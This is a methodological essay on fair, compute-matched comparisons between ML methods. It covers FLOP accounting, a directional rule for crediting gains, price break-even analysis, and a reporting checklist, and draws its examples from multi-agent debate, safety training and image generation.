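If every paper chose its own unit, readers could not compare their results. FLOPs are the best candidate for a common unit because they don't depend on hardware or prices. Anyone can estimate them from a model's size and the number of tokens it processed, even years later.

Published FLOP figures are not all calculated the same way. *SLDBench v2* (2026), a benchmark built from the results of earlier training runs, sorts its sources' compute figures by origin. Some sources reported FLOPs directly, while for others the benchmark's developers derived FLOPs from the 6ND rule. One dataset had a column named "cost_flops" that contained the number of parameters. Even careful counts can follow different rules. For example, He and colleagues counted backward passes at half the rate Howe and colleagues used.

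FLOP counts also can't establish how much time or money a method takes. *Divide and Learn* (2026), a paper on optimization algorithms, states that there is no fixed conversion between operation counts and wall-clock time, but it still finds its FLOP estimates reliable for comparing the computational efficiency of the methods it tests.

Tokens would make a worse common unit. *SaltBench* (2026), which measures how different working methods affect AI-written software, points out that each company counts its own categories of tokens and that the price of a token varies between models.

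A reasonable compromise is to report FLOPs in every paper, along with the formula used to calculate them, and to match methods on the unit that fits the claim. When that unit isn't FLOPs, the researcher can check whether matching on FLOPs gives the same verdict.

### When to credit a gain

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a method for making such checks, called Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation (PACE). It records six resources for each system:

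- thinking tokens, which the model writes while reasoning
- total tokens, read and written
- money
- latency
- independent samples
- calls to outside tools, such as a program that tests code

PACE never adds different resources together, and it reports FLOPs separately. For each resource, the researcher states whether the two systems had equal amounts, roughly equal amounts, or amounts that were measured and differed, or whether nobody reported the figure.

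Two systems can rarely match on all six resources, so the researcher declares beforehand which ones the comparison will hold equal. The six cover only what a system uses while answering, so a comparison that involves safety training would also need to include training FLOPs and hours of human work.

The method then applies a directional rule. Let s be a system's score and r_j the amount it uses of resource j. For a new method A and a rival B:

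- Credit A with a gain over B if s_A > s_B and r_B,j ≥ r_A,j for every declared resource j.
- Deny the gain if s_A ≤ s_B and r_B,j ≤ r_A,j for every declared resource j.
- Otherwise, call the result undetermined.

The amounts don't have to be equal. If the rival had more of everything and still did worse, a lack of resources can't explain its loss. The new method's extra resources gave it no advantage if the rival did at least as well with less of everything. A difference in score supports a claim of improvement only if it is larger than chance variation.

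Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this rule to 516 multi-agent configurations from nine published studies. Of these, 356 failed to beat an alternative that used no more compute, 51 beat an alternative that used at least as much, and the result for the other 109 was undetermined.

In the tests of debate by Ferreira and colleagues, the result is clearest on common-sense questions. A vote among nine answers got more questions right than debate did, used fewer generated and total tokens, and took 12 minutes per 100 questions instead of 21. Under the rule, debate therefore shows no gain whichever of these units the researcher chooses. The same holds for the averages over all tasks. Debate did beat a single answer, but it used more of every unit, so that result doesn't show whether debate is better at equal compute.

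The choice of resources can still matter on other tasks. On grade-school problems, the two methods were about equally accurate. Debate generated 16% fewer tokens than nine votes but processed over three times as many in total, so a researcher who declared both resources would have to call the result undetermined. Debate would also come out ahead on PACE's count of independent samples, because it uses three and voting uses nine. But both methods call the model nine times, so having fewer independent samples does not save time or money.

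The rule works for safety training too. In the comparison by Coalson and Hong, continuous adversarial training (CAT) was less robust than fail-closed alignment. By the estimates given earlier, CAT also used more passes, so under the rule, fail-closed alignment counts as a gain in that unit. DeepRefusal was less robust too, but it used only half as many passes per update as fail-closed alignment, so that comparison is undetermined until somebody gives DeepRefusal at least as many passes over its whole run.

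### Could different prices change the ranking?

If one method uses no more of any resource than another, it can't cost more at any set of prices. With p_j as the price of resource j, the difference in cost between methods A and B is

cost_A − cost_B = Σ p_j (r_A,j − r_B,j).

Prices are never negative. If A uses no more of anything, every term in the sum is zero or less.

In the earlier constructed ledgers, best-of-four sampling used fewer FLOPs and fewer hours of human work than adversarial training. If the developer pays a fixed rate per FLOP and per hour of work, sampling is cheaper whatever the rates are.

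Developers usually rent GPUs by the hour, however, so the test should use GPU-hours. If memory traffic slowed sampling to a tenth of the assumed speed, sampling would need about 112 GPU-hours, compared with 16 for adversarial training. It would then use 96 more GPU-hours but save 45 hours of human work. At a wage of $40 an hour, adversarial training would be cheaper only if the rent exceeded 45 × $40 / 96, or about $19 per GPU-hour. The assumed rent was $3, so the conclusion that sampling is cheaper is fairly safe.

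The flip price is useful because readers can compare it with their own prices. They can likewise compare the break-even volume with their own number of queries.

The grade-school debates give a real case. Ferreira and colleagues report that debaters read roughly ten times as many tokens as voters. Combined with the ratios above, this implies approximately the following amounts:

| | Voting | Debate | Difference |
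|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 100 | 84 | −16 |
| Tokens read | 38 | 380 | +342 |

Debate uses less compute only if each token the model writes counts as more than 342/16, or about 21, tokens that it reads. The factor of ten is rough, but the threshold stays between 20 and 24 for any factor from 8 to 12.

*TraceBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that diagnose faults, lists prices for four models. For each model, output costs four to six times as much as new input, so debate would cost more than voting with any of them.

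Prompt caching could change this, because cached input costs a tenth as much as new input on three of the models. Debate would become the cheaper method on those models if about 80% to 85% of all input came from the cache, assuming the same share for both methods. Debate would probably fall short of that share, because each round's input includes new answers from the other debaters. On the fourth model, the methods would cost about the same even if all the input were cached.

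### When each FLOP costs more

A saving in FLOPs can disappear in another unit if the method uses its FLOPs less efficiently. Suppose the rival needs F FLOPs to reach a given level of safety, and each one takes c seconds. The new method reaches the same level with g times fewer FLOPs, but each takes h times as long. Its total time is

(F/g) × hc = Fc × (h/g).

This is less than the rival's Fc only if g is greater than h. The same formula works for dollars or energy.

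For example, suppose a new defence uses one-sixth as many FLOPs as its rival, so g = 6. If its many small steps make each FLOP take four times as long, it finishes in two-thirds of the rival's time. If they make each FLOP take eight times as long, it takes a third longer than the rival.

*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) gives measurements for two methods that steer a model's answers towards several goals at once, such as being helpful and harmless. GenARM makes three forward passes per token and takes 22.3 seconds per prompt. CAGE, the paper's own method, makes the same number of passes but also runs a solver, and takes 67.0 seconds. If passes stand in for FLOPs, h is about 3.

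The paper reports that CAGE balances the goals significantly better, which is a fair result at equal passes. At equal time, GenARM could make three times as many passes, for example by writing three answers and keeping the best. If GenARM needed four answers to match one from CAGE, g would be 4 and GenARM would take 89 seconds, so CAGE would still be faster at 67 seconds. If GenARM needed only two answers, it would take 45 seconds and CAGE would be slower. These times assume that GenARM writes its answers one after another, and they exclude the time needed to choose among them.

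The value of h depends on the machine and its load. DNAlign's slowdown, for example, fell from 2.4-fold for single prompts to about 1.2-fold in batches of ten. If such a defence had a g of 2, it would be slower than its rival on a personal device and faster on a busy server. Researchers should therefore measure h under the conditions their claim describes.

The test also requires the methods to be equally safe. On the Qwen model, the LAT-ReFT method of He and colleagues used 1.7 times fewer FLOPs than ordinary latent adversarial training. Each of its FLOPs took about 1.5 times as long, so LAT-ReFT was still slightly faster. But it was also less robust to guided attacks, so g = 1.7 is not the saving at equal safety. Finding the right value would require training LAT-ReFT until it is equally robust, if that is possible, or weakening ordinary latent adversarial training to match.

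### Giving the rival the larger budget

When two units of compute give the rival method different budgets, the cautious choice is to give it the larger budget. Li, Chen and Cheng (2026) did this for image generators in *Co-Evolving Paths and Flows via Path–Flow Alignment*. Their method trains a second network alongside the generator, while the rival continues ordinary training.

For the smallest model, the new method used 1.435 × 10^18 FLOPs, while 12,000 steps of ordinary training used 0.335 × 10^18. Matching on FLOPs would therefore allow 12,000 × 1.435/0.335, or about 51,400, steps of ordinary training. Matching on GPU-hours allowed 61,100 steps, because the new method used the GPUs less efficiently. The last two columns show FID, an image-quality score where lower is better.

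| Parameters | Rival steps at equal FLOPs | Rival steps at equal GPU-hours | Rival's best FID | New method's FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 million | about 51,400 | 61,100 | 9.022 | 8.359 |
| 130 million | about 24,000 | 36,600 | 4.981 | 4.415 |
| 675 million | about 16,100 | 22,800 | 2.091 | 1.825 |

The GPU-hour budget was 19% to 52% larger than the FLOP budget. The new method did better on all three models, so its result counts as a gain in both units under the directional rule.

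Li and colleagues also tuned the baseline, ordinary training. On the 130-million-parameter model, 12,000 steps of ordinary training reached an FID of 5.057 with tuned settings and 5.533 with the original ones. Against the untuned baseline, the new method's improvement would have looked like 20% instead of 13%.

More compute doesn't always improve the rival method's results. On the largest model, longer training worsened its FID to 2.147, so Li and colleagues compared their method with the rival's best result, the model before that training. A compute budget should be an upper limit, with the rival method free to use any amount up to it.

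This approach can confirm a gain but can't rule one out. If the new method had lost at the larger budget, the rival might have won only because of its extra steps, and the researcher would need to run the comparison at the smaller budget too.

Matching the training budget also does not fix how much compute each query may use. In another test, Li and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one using at least as many training FLOPs. The earlier method had the better FID with two generation steps per image (79.2 against 170.8), but the new method did better with 40 steps (9.1 against 11.6).

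Some rival methods can't be set to use exactly the budget. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) points out that a user can choose between two systems at random to reach any average cost and accuracy on the line between them. If a method can draw either four or eight samples and the budget allows six, it can draw four for a random half of the queries and eight for the rest. This works less well for testing resistance to attack, because attackers who can retry may keep trying until they get the weaker setting.

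### How matched comparisons go wrong

A researcher who measures compute in many units can pick the most favourable one after seeing the results. Readers should be suspicious if the unit doesn't fit the claim, or if a paper measures several resources but compares the methods on only one. The best protection is to declare the unit in advance, along with the rule for calculating it.

*SaltBench* shows why the rule matters. Its researchers registered how they would calculate dollar costs before calculating them. An outside reader noticed that the registered method charged twice for one company's thinking tokens, because the output count already included them. The researchers checked 36,510 requests, confirmed the mistake and corrected the method before they had any dollar results that could influence them.

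Trying many versions of a method causes a similar problem. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a choice among 20 multi-agent designs, none of which had a real advantage. Ignoring the search for the best design produced false claims of a gain in 24.6% of cases, compared with 2.0% for a nested procedure. The search also used 5.83 times as much compute.

Sometimes the rival method was never tuned for a small compute budget. Dehghani and colleagues give the example of an image network trained on a short or a long schedule. The short schedule lowers the learning rate earlier, so the network does better at first but ends at a lower accuracy than it would on the long schedule. A researcher who stops the long run early will therefore underestimate how well the rival could perform with a small compute budget. A rival's score may have this problem if it was taken partway through a longer run, especially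 if it was still rising quickly.

Shrinking a competing model to match FLOPs can also put it at a disadvantage. Dehghani and colleagues criticize one comparison in which researchers cut the competing model to 20 million parameters and six layers, while the new model had 425 million parameters and 40 layers. They recommend showing several matched comparisons when no single one is fair.

Dehghani and colleagues also warn against claims that a method is almost as good as its rival for far less training compute. The rival's developers may have aimed for the best possible result without trying to save compute. With different settings, the rival might reach the same slightly lower quality with just as little compute, or do better. The compute gap between R2D2 and CAT, for example, shrank considerably once a later version of R2D2 reused its attacked examples. A paper that makes such a claim should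 tune the rival for the smaller compute budget and report its result.

Reaching a target sooner doesn't show which method is better beyond that target. Dehghani and colleagues note that a method could reach one level of quality twice as fast as another method but never reach a higher one. In safety work, a method that quickly cuts the attack success rate from 50% to 10% may be the wrong choice for a developer who needs 1%.

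Finally, a method may be unable to use its full budget. In the tests of Ferreira and colleagues, a software limit cut short the voters' reasoning. For some models, the scoring program could find an answer in as few as 60% of the voting responses, and correcting the limit raised voting accuracy by up to 34 points. The warning signs are truncated or empty answers and actual use far below the budget.

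### A reporting checklist

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi provides a seven-part reporting card for multi-agent systems. The list below adapts it to safety methods and adds the tests from this section.

1. State the claim, the unit of matching and the reason the unit fits. Say whether you chose the unit before seeing the results.
2. Publish the ledger for both methods, with one-off and per-query costs on separate lines. Mark missing figures as unknown, not as zero.
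3. Give FLOPs in every case, with the counting formula, and say whether you measured or estimated them.
4. Report what each method actually used as well as its limit, and count truncated, empty and failed responses.
5. Describe how you tuned each method, how many versions you tried and how much compute that took. Tune the rival at the budget you give it.
6. Give both methods the same tools and judges.
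7. Say whether the rival used more or less of each declared resource, then credit the gain, deny it or call it undetermined. Include the uncertainty in the scores.
8. If the units disagree, run the rival at the larger budget and report its best result within that limit.
9. If neither method is cheaper in every resource, give the price or number of queries at which the order flips. For a saving in FLOPs, give g and h.
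10. Name the hardware, load, software versions, prices and date behind any figure in seconds or dollars.
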